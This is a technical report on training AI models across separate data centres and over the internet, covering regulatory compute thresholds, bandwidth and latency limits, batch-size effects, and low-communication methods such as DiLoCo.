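It is too early to say whether the forecast for the EU threshold is right. Epoch AI's 33 models are hardly more than the starting count. They accumulated at about 14 a year in the little over two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Reaching the forecast's low end of 103 models by the end of 2028 would take about 20 new models a year from mid-2025, and reaching the median of 165 would take about 38.

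These totals also differ from the number of models that EU regulators will have to supervise. Some models will never be on sale in the EU, and it was unclear whether the rules would cover image and video generators. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning leave out companies that modify someone else's model, and their data omit some less prominent models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median forecast for the start of 2030 is over 200. Epoch AI counts a base model and any versions trained further from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, count once.

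With 2027 only weeks away, the conservative scenario looks more likely than it did. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Other developers may differ, and few have published comparable figures.

### Who is still limited by hardware

Anthropic's case also shows that large developers now have enough hardware to cross the legal thresholds. The New Carlisle site alone could pass 10^26 in three and a half days. If Anthropic trains a model with less than that, it has presumably decided that a bigger run isn't worth the cost or the delay. The same goes for OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which each use at least one site with 100,000 or more H100-equivalents. Huawei's Horinger site is also in that range and could reach 10^26 in about a month.

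For these companies, pooling chips across sites would make almost no difference to when they cross 10^25 or 10^26. It could save a few days on a project that takes months.

Smaller organisations may not have enough chips to reach the thresholds alone. Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 11,000 H100s, and reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,100. An organisation with fewer chips than a threshold requires would have to rent more or join forces with others to reach it in a reasonable time. One with somewhat more could reach it alone, but might still pool to finish sooner.

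Pooling could also matter for runs far above the legal thresholds. In nine months, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, 140 times the threshold in the state laws. A larger run in that time would need a bigger site, several sites working together, or a switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

Developers could reach that limit fairly soon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, estimated that if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. On current projections, no single site will have that many until QTS Cedar Rapids expands in November 2027. Developers will also be less able to compensate with longer runs, since Epoch AI expects training times to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. To stay on the fivefold trend, a company would then have to build larger sites faster or train across several of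 them.

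## What stops many sites from working as one cluster?

Chips at different sites can train one model together, but in ordinary training they must exchange a huge amount of data after every step. One exchange takes days over home internet connections but a fraction of a second over dedicated fibre. The other obstacles are distance, slow or broken equipment, and a limit on how much work can usefully be done in a single step.

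### The training step

A training run often consists of hundreds of thousands of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, typically millions of tokens. The backward pass then produces the gradient, a list of the direction and size of the proposed change to each parameter. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

In data parallelism, many groups of chips share the work of each step:

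1. Every group starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group processes its own share of the batch and computes a gradient.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each group applies the average to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But no group can start the next step until it has the average, so the fast groups wait for the slow ones, and all of them wait for the network.

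The groups usually combine their gradients through a procedure called all-reduce, in which they pass partial sums along and then distribute the total, rather than all sending their full gradients to each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that with N groups, each has to receive 2(N − 1)/N numbers per parameter. This is one for two groups and nearly two for a hundred, so the traffic at each site less than doubles however many sites are added beyond two.

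### Splitting the model itself

Data parallelism requires each group of chips to hold the whole model, which is too big for one chip, so developers also split the model within each group. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer's calculations and must combine their results before the model can continue. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) rules out tensor parallelism between sites because the exchanges are too frequent. It also rules out spreading the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model across sites, because tokens would have to travel back and forth at each layer.

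Pipeline parallelism gives whole layers to different chips, so one site could hold the first half of the layers and another the second half. Data then crosses between sites at only one point in the model, but the second site is idle until the first results arrive, and the first site later waits for error information to come back. Developers reduce the idle time by splitting the batch into small pieces and working on several at once. The best order of work depends on the delay between the sites. Chen and colleagues adapted the order to the delay and cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with standard schedules, in tests that imitated slow links inside one supercomputer.

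Splitting a model by layers (pipeline parallelism) is more complicated than data parallelism, but it can be faster on slow links. Chen and colleagues simulated training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model at two sites. With a link of 32 gigabits per second (Gbps), the pipeline was about three times as fast as data parallelism. With very fast links, the difference disappeared. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) also favours pipelines between regions, because the intermediate results are usually much smaller than a full gradient.

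Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens in the batch, while data-parallel traffic depends only on the size of the model. Data parallelism is also simpler to organise, and most plans for joining large sites use it.

### Bandwidth

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its gradient takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 Mbps and would take about two days to send the gradient once. The model's training data and batch size imply about 235,000 steps, so sending the gradient once per step would take about 1,300 years.

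Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the same run would take 5,000 years. It assumes 32-bit numbers, which doubles the data, and counts a download as well as an upload, which doubles it again. Each exchange then takes about eight days. By either estimate, ordinary data parallelism is impossible over home connections.

Dedicated fibre is about two million times as fast. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial link between two data centres 83 km apart, which the company says can carry 136 terabits per second (Tbps). The table compares this link with the internet speeds in Epoch AI's examples and with two kinds of connection from Chen and colleagues.

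| Connection | Speed | One transfer of 1.3 TB | 235,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbps | 2 days | 1,300 years |
| Cloud machines in distant regions | up to 5 Gbps | 36 minutes | 16 years |
| Business internet | 10 Gbps | 18 minutes | 8 years |
| One port between nearby campuses | 200 Gbps | 54 seconds | 146 days |
| WhiteFibre's link | 136 Tbps | 0.08 seconds | 5 hours |

*Each transfer is one 16-bit gradient in one direction, at full speed.*

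Large sites can use many ports at once, so the middle rows are not hard limits.

Whether a transfer time is acceptable depends on how long each training step takes to compute. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take just under nine days, or about 3.2 seconds per step. The WhiteFibre link would add 0.08 seconds, or 2.5%. With 100,000 H100s, each step would take 0.32 seconds, and the same transfer would add 25%. Faster sites therefore need faster links between them, even when the model stays the same size.

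Chips can hide part of this delay by sending finished parts of the gradient while they calculate the rest. But even the best links between sites are slow compared with the network inside a single site. Google Cloud says its Virgo network can connect 134,000 TPU chips, with up to 47,000 Tbps of capacity between the two halves of the cluster. That is about 350 times the capacity of the WhiteFibre link.

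### Latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives, and adding more fibre does not reduce it. Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or about 5 microseconds per kilometre. A round trip over 83 km therefore takes at least 0.83 milliseconds, and WhiteFibre guarantees 0.9 milliseconds.

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip, and somewhat more in practice because cables do not run in straight lines. With one round trip per step, a run of 235,000 steps would lose about 43 minutes.

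Tensor parallelism would lose far more time. If a model has 100 layers and the sites exchange results once per layer in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, every step includes 200 round trips. At 11 milliseconds each, they add 2.2 seconds to a step that might otherwise take three. Designers place chips close together for this reason even within a single campus. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck in connecting chips tightly.

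Latency also limits how large any training run can be in a fixed time, because steps must run one after another and each takes a minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this limit at about 10^31 FLOP for a three-month run with technology like today's, however many chips the developer has. Under their baseline assumptions, moving data starts to reduce utilisation noticeably above about 10^28 FLOP. Both figures are for ordinary clusters, so a single site would also face some of the communication problems of multi-site training.

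### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what it would take to spread a very large pretraining run across distant sites. It starts from the observation that hardly any location in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to a new data centre, but many existing power plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare.

The hypothetical cluster has 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts available. Together they hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs, with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, the GPUs could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, which is 500 times the threshold in the state laws. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

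A 4,800 km ring of fibre joins the sites, and each site exchanges data only with its two neighbours. Partial sums travel around the ring in both directions until every site has the complete gradient. Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Each exchange is meant to take under 250 milliseconds, or about 5% of the step.

The gradient contains about 1.15 quadrillion bits. Sending that much in time requires 6,000 Tbps between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. At that speed the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds, and latency around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. Even if all the chips are idle during the exchange, the 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

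The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for installing the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is small compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. Epoch AI concludes that the run is technically feasible, and that power shortages at individual sites are unlikely to slow AI development much.

*GeoPipe* (2025), which presents a system for training across data centres, however, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because they are expensive and stand idle much of the time. Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the buyer's budget. A few hundred million dollars is a small expense for a company spending $240 billion, but most universities and start-ups that want to combine a few hundred chips each could not afford it.

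Epoch AI does not expect companies to split a cluster across many sites if they can avoid it. A single campus is simpler to run, needs permits from fewer authorities, and lets developers adopt future training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can get power for, and to link several of these sites for clusters above about 10 gigawatts. US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, which gives companies a reason to build smaller sites.

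The estimated 5% slowdown assumes that training would work with batches of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch had 63 million. If Epoch AI's hypothetical model needed batches that small, the run would have 32 million steps of about 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.22-second exchange at each step would make training about 80% longer.

### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample of the training text, and the gradient computed from it estimates the best direction for all the text. As in an opinion poll, going from 10 respondents to 1,000 improves the estimate a lot, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 hardly matters. A larger batch at first lets the model learn more per step, so training needs fewer steps. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text to the batch helps very little.

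The critical batch size marks the transition. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that training runs on a range of tasks fit a simple relationship, which one can write as two formulas:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

To reach a given level of performance, a training run with a batch size of B tokens needs S steps and D training tokens. S approaches its minimum, S_min, when batches are very large, and D approaches its minimum, D_min, when they are very small. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals D_min / S_min. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum number of both steps and tokens.

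Suppose that S_min is 100,000 steps and B_crit is 60 million tokens, so D_min is 6 trillion tokens. All the runs in this table would produce equally good models:

| Batch size | Steps | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 500,000 | 7.5 trillion |
| 30 million | 300,000 | 9 trillion |
| 60 million | 200,000 | 12 trillion |
| 120 million | 150,000 | 18 trillion |
| 240 million | 125,000 | 30 trillion |

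If a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes the same time, so training time depends only on the number of steps. Raising the batch size from 15 to 30 million tokens takes twice the chips and cuts training time by 40%, while raising it from 60 to 240 million takes four times the chips and cuts training time by 37.5%.

That last change also multiplies training compute by 2.5, because the model processes 2.5 times as many tokens. The extra operations count towards a compute threshold even though the model is no better. In this example, a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP with pooled chips to get a model it could have trained with smaller batches using 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

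The developer could instead keep the batch at 60 million tokens and divide it among more chips. This wastes no tokens, but it shortens only the computation in each step. The exchange takes as long as before, so it accounts for a growing share of the time.

Larger training runs can use larger batches. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, and that model size makes little difference. Four times as much data therefore allows about twice as many chips to work efficiently in parallel. Epoch AI extrapolated this result to get its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because the paper's experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters and Epoch AI applied the result to a model with 72 trillion.

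The original formula is only approximate. It implies that a batch of one token is most efficient, but Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that very small batches also give worse results in practice. This matters little for pooling, where the problem is batches that are too large.

The limit may also rise as training methods improve. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes. Models kept improving as the batch grew when trained with Muon, the newer optimiser, but not with the standard AdamW. The experiments included batches of up to 75 million tokens, and the result held for runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If it also holds for frontier models, more sites could work together before returns diminish.

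The largest useful batch also depends on the task. In tests by McCandlish and colleagues, it ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million game observations for an RL system learning the complex video game Dota 2.

### Slow sites and mixed chips

A site that finishes late, known as a straggler, delays all the others. Suppose one site has 60,000 H100s, another has 40,000, and each gets half of every batch. The larger site would be idle for a third of the time, and the pair would train no faster than 80,000 chips. Dividing the batch 60 to 40 solves the problem, and Epoch AI's plan for the 23 sites also divides each batch by capacity.

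Developers can treat mixed chip types in much the same way, provided they divide the work by measured speed, not peak speed. Memory also varies, so a site whose chips have less memory may have to spread each copy of the model over more of them. In a pipeline, developers have to divide the layers so that each stage takes about the same time, because the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline.

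A fixed division of the batch among sites cannot correct for a connection whose speed changes from one minute to the next. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) reports an experiment that connected Amazon cloud machines with computers at several universities. The time to receive a gradient differed between sites and fluctuated widely as internet traffic and routes changed.

Dedicated links reduce this variation, but the software also has to suit the distance. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that a protocol many AI clusters use to move data directly between machines' memories does not extend naturally to long-distance networks. The system in *GeoPipe* avoids this problem by using an optical network designed to keep delay constant and lose no data. The test used 64 AI processors in three data centres, so it does not show whether the system would work for clusters of a million chips.

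### Failures

At a rate of one hardware failure every 30 minutes per 100,000 GPUs, Epoch AI's 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure about every 50 seconds, whether they were at one site or 23. Developers regularly save the state of the model so that, after a failure, they can replace the broken part and resume from the last saved copy. Coordinating this across many sites takes additional engineering.

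Long-distance links can also fail, for example when a cable is cut, and each site depends on its own power supply. If each of the 23 sites were available 99% of the time and failures were independent, all 23 would be available together only 79% of the time.

The damage from losing a site depends on how the developer has split the work. In data parallelism, every site has a complete copy of the model, so the software can in principle drop a failed site and divide its share of the work among the others. Losing one of 23 equal sites would then reduce the speed by about 4%. In a pipeline, each site holds only some of the model's layers, so losing one stops training unless another site has a copy of its layers.

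Home computers are worse in all these ways, since they vary widely in speed and their owners can switch them off at any time. Epoch AI still expects good engineering to make such networks manageable and considers low bandwidth the bigger problem. Developers who train over the internet therefore mostly try to send less data. One method, DiLoCo, has sites exchange updates only once every few dozen or few hundred steps.

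## How do low-communication methods get round slow networks, and what do they cost?

Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then combine the copies. In tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters, training across two to four sites works almost as well as ordinary training. With eight or more sites, the model usually ends up somewhat worse, and making up the difference takes extra compute.

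### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. It works in rounds, as Douillard, Feng and colleagues explained in *DiLoCo* (2023):

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the shared model.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using a standard optimiser such as AdamW. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
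3. Each site works out how much its parameters have changed since the start of the round, and sends that change to the others.
4. The sites average the changes.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the shared model, which every site then copies for the next round.

The outer optimiser has momentum, which means that it remembers earlier rounds and moves further in directions that keep recurring. If M sites start from parameters θ and site m ends the round at θ_m, the update is:

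Δ = average of (θ − θ_m) over the M sites

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is the memory of earlier rounds, μ is how much of it carries over (often 0.9), and η sets the size of the update. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new model would be the average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues tried updates without momentum and got clearly worse models.

In the earlier example, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is trained in 235,000 steps on 10,000 H100s. If the chips are split equally between two sites with a 10 Gbps connection, each exchange takes 18 minutes, and exchanging after every step would take eight years in total. Exchanging every 500 steps (H = 500) reduces the number of exchanges to 470, which take about six days. The computing takes nine days, so the whole run would take about 15.

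In the original experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token (lower is better). Ordinary training with a batch eight times as large reached 15.30 on the same amount of data and compute. Ordinary training with the original batch size and eight times as many steps did best, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore beat the obvious way of using eight times as many chips, but it used compute less efficiently than training one step after another.

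Raising H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Going from 16 to 64 workers, each doing the same number of steps, quadrupled the compute but left perplexity almost unchanged.

*OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication of DiLoCo, trained a model across four countries on two continents. It examines the method's compute efficiency and how well it scales to more workers, and concludes that the method is effective in some situations but cannot always replace ordinary training.

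### Sending the update in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each exchange still involves the whole model, and training stops until it is over. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- The sites exchange a few layers at a time on a rota, so there is no sudden burst of traffic.
- Training continues while a piece is in transit, and each site merges the result when it arrives.
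- Each number in the update takes up 4 bits.

In the two-site example, sending 4-bit numbers would cut each exchange from 18 minutes to four and a half. If the developer also split the model into 20 pieces, each piece would take about 13 seconds to send, or roughly four training steps. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, so the exchanges could happen entirely in the background and the run would again take about nine days.

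In a test on a model with a billion parameters, using two copies, H = 100 and 250 billion tokens, ordinary training and the streaming version both ended with a loss of 2.45. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the streaming version 11, which is 400 times less. A factor of 100 comes from exchanging less often and a factor of 4 from compression. On a 1 Gbps link, the estimated training time was 1,097 hours for ordinary training and under 9 hours for the streaming version. The streaming model scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and about two points lower on a third.

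The parts of the method seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test that kept the five-step delay but exchanged the whole 1.5-billion-parameter model at once. Training became unstable and failed within about 900 steps, and even sooner with the settings from the streaming paper.

DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each site stores the shared model and the outer optimiser's momentum as well as its own copy. That is five numbers per parameter instead of three. The streaming version can keep most of the extra numbers in the host computer's memory and load them as needed. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the extra memory on the chips from 66% to about 2%.

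### Compressing updates further

Just sending updates in fewer bits stops working below about 4 bits. In a Google test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), gets down to 2 bits per value by leaving out most of the update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). In every block of 4,096 numbers, each participant sends only the 64 largest. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take as uncompressed 32-bit numbers. Since participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than with ordinary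 data parallelism.

Each participant stores the 4,032 numbers it does not send and adds them to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually grows large enough to send. This is called error feedback. In tests of Streaming DiLoCo, dropping part of an update did more harm than using fewer bits, probably because the tests did not use error feedback.

With this compression, a home connection could upload an update for the DeepSeek-sized model in about 40 minutes instead of two days. But every participant also has to download everyone else's updates, so the traffic grows with the number of participants.

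### Letting sites run out of step

In all these versions, a slow or broken site can still hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, presents a version that avoids this. Each site, which the paper calls a learner, trains continuously. A separate program running on ordinary processors, the syncer, holds the shared model and handles one of its 24 pieces at each step:

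1. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments this was just one.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others.
3. It collects the piece from the learners that have reported and averages their changes, giving more weight to those that have processed more data.
4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new piece to all the learners, which continue training in the meantime.

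If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out. When it recovers, it copies the current model from a healthy learner and rejoins.

The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, compares this with 27% for a conventional system that stops completely at each failure. The fairer comparison is with a conventional system that can carry on without the failed chips, for which the figure was 58%.

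The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. One with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with these simulated failures, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for the conventional model trained without failures. The paper also treats the two methods as matched in a separate comparison without failures, at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Text scores there were within a point of each other, but the decoupled models scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on image tasks at every size.

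According to the paper, however, a 2025 experiment with DiLoCo by Acker and colleagues, who used their own version of the method, produced worse models than ordinary training.

In another experiment directly relevant to pooling, eight learners used two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest were 18% slower than the fastest. The learners spent 84% of their time training when the syncer waited for all eight and 100% when it didn't, with similar benchmark results.

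The second experiment added temporary chips to a run. Four learners were always available, and up to 12 more joined for part of the time, enough to do half the run's operations at four times the normal speed. Perfect use of the extra chips would have cut training time to 62.5% of the original. Decoupled DiLoCo cut it to 62%, and conventional training cut it to 80%.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same connections. The paper calls the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for faster links.

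### How the penalty changes with model size and number of sites

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, made the most systematic comparison with ordinary training. They tuned the settings for each method on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight copies and H = 30. They then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

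The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training. The figures in brackets are the compute DiLoCo would need to reach the same loss, as a multiple of what ordinary training needs.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% (1.15×) | +2.0% (1.5×) | +3.9% (2.2×) |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% (1.03×) | +0.5% (1.11×) | +1.3% (1.32×) |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% (0.97×) | +0.3% (1.06×) | +1.1% (1.25×) |
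| 10 billion | −0.2% (0.96×) | +0.3% (1.06×) | not tested |

*The multiples are calculated from the study's scaling curve for ordinary training, on which loss falls by about 3.2% for each doubling of compute.*

The loss penalty grows with the number of model copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger. Loss falls so slowly with compute that closing even a small gap can take a lot of extra compute. For eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model, a 1.1% higher loss amounts to a pooling efficiency of about 80%, even with no network delay.

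The penalty may not keep shrinking. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models predict that DiLoCo with four copies would overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still 0.3% worse, about the same as at 2.4 billion. This may only mean that the predicted settings were slightly off, since the team did not tune the larger models individually.

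The apparent advantage with two copies seems to come at least partly from DiLoCo's outer optimiser, which a developer with one site could also use. DiLoCo with a single copy, which involves no communication between sites, had a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size. Compared with single-copy DiLoCo, two copies of the 10-billion-parameter model did equally well and four did 0.5% worse, which corresponds to about 10% more compute.

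Epoch AI interprets the same study as showing that going from one to eight copies requires 1.5 times as much compute. If each further eightfold increase multiplied the compute by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a single site. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the data.

The penalty arises partly because the copies divide the batch between them. With eight copies, each learns from an eighth of the tokens at every step, so its estimates of the best direction are noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified version of DiLoCo, that using more copies at the same total batch size increases the noise. The copies also drift apart between exchanges. In Google's experiments, their changes were almost at right angles, and averaging 16 such changes gives a step only about a quarter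 as long as each one. Google's team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, which raised the average text score with 16 copies from 52.7% to 54.5%.

Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates large batches better than ordinary training does, and that its best batch size increases with the number of model copies. A pooled run can therefore take fewer steps, which partly offsets the limit that the critical batch size places on adding chips.

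Research in 2026 has concentrated on training with more copies of the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compared methods using 8 to 128 copies and equal compute. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with Muon inside each site and changing how the updates are combined each improved on standard DiLoCo, and using both worked better still.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested training with 8 to 96 copies of a model. AdamW rescales each gradient before applying it, so even after a single step, averaging the copies gives a different result from averaging the gradients first. Optimisers that spread the noise evenly in all directions are less affected by this. At 96 copies, the best of these optimisers reduced the loss of quality by up to 6% compared with existing methods. The gap to ordinary training also narrowed as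 models and datasets grew, but using more copies still produced a worse model for the same total amount of data.

### Models too large for one participant

DiLoCo, like ordinary data parallelism, needs a full copy of the model at every site, which excludes most small participants but not large data centres. Training a model with 100 billion parameters using 32-bit numbers normally takes about 1.2 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results.

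Pipeline methods avoid this because each participant holds only a few layers. Epoch AI's review describes one such system, SWARM, and explains why slow connections matter less for larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passing between participants but quadruples each participant's computation, so communication takes a smaller share of the time.

The intermediate results that participants send each other are still large for an internet connection. The start-up Pluralis Research designed its models so that these results can be described with fewer numbers, which makes them up to 100 times smaller. It used this method to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

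Systems of this kind assign several machines to each group of layers and redirect the work when one drops out. Developers can also combine the two approaches by running several pipelines, each holding one copy of the model, and exchanging updates between them as in DiLoCo. This allows larger models but brings back the penalty for having many copies.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

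In RL, most of the machines only generate answers, so they do not need to exchange gradients. A central trainer sends them the current model, which they use to attempt tasks. They send back their answers, which are only text and so take up little space. The trainer scores the answers, updates the model and sends out the new version. The machines generating answers do not have to communicate with each other, so they can be anywhere.

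According to Epoch AI, generating answers also takes more GPU-hours than training on them, even though training takes more operations. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, whereas the trainer can process a finished answer all at once.

The remaining bottleneck is sending out the new model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes and would take about eight and a half minutes to download at 1 Gbps. There are two ways to reduce this delay.

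The first is to let the machines keep working with a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates old, while the new one arrives. *RollArt* (2025) found that because generation takes so long, the transfer and the trainer's own computing can both run during it without adding to the total time.

The second is to send only the parameters that have changed. A single RL update is so small that most parameters, rounded to 16 bits, stay exactly the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) used this to cut transfers more than 100-fold over the public internet, without affecting training. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving. In the example, the download would take about five seconds. In both systems, every machine ends up with an exact copy of the new model.

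Unreliable machines also cause less trouble. In *AuroraRL* (2026), each machine has a time limit for its task. If it misses the deadline, the system gives the task to another machine, so the rest of the network does not have to wait.

RL needs a capable pretrained model to start from, so it cannot replace a large pretraining run. It is also an inefficient way to reach a threshold measured in FLOP. Chips perform relatively few operations when generating answers because they have to wait for data from memory, so 10,000 chips generating answers add less to the total than 10,000 chips doing pretraining.

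### The gap to frontier scale

No published experiment with these methods comes near the size of a frontier training run. In the largest controlled comparison, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. This took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 3,000 times less than the 10^26 threshold and also below the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

Covenant-72B is larger, at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its benchmark scores are broadly similar to those of older models of the same size, but those models used different training data and methods. Nobody trained the same model at a single site for comparison, so the run doesn't measure the penalty from low-communication training.

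Researchers also don't know how well the best settings carry over to much larger models. Repeating a frontier run with different learning rates and exchange intervals is too expensive, so a developer has to predict the best values from small runs. Charles and colleagues predicted them successfully for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and *DistP* (2026) proposes rules for predicting them from a single small model. A frontier model may have a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in these tests.

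Google's reliability results are also mostly simulated. The experiments ran on only a few thousand chips, with failures modeled on a system of up to 2.4 million.

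## What has been trained across separate sites so far?

Several large companies have trained frontier models across linked buildings or data centres, and some of those models took more than 10^25 FLOP. Independent groups have trained much smaller models over the internet. The largest of these known to be finished, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

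*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says that policy debates often conflate distributed and decentralised training. It calls training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates distant clusters, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the chips and nobody is in central control. Most training runs over the internet so far fall in between, because a small team designed the model and ran the software while others supplied the chips.

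### Companies that link their own data centres

Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, with several clusters at each site, according to public statements collected by Lockwood. It grouped its TPU chips into "superpods" of 4,096, each holding a copy of the model, and used ordinary data parallelism between them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a similar scale to GPT-4.

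Google has several campuses that would suit this kind of training. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* describes three sites in Iowa and Nebraska that are about 15 miles (24 km) apart, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away. SemiAnalysis expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Google has not disclosed the distances between the sites it used to train Gemini.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. One of its papers, quoted by Lockwood, describes training jobs that fill most of a data centre, or several data centres on the same electricity grid. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, but it almost certainly passed 10^25, since the model is a larger successor to GPT-4.

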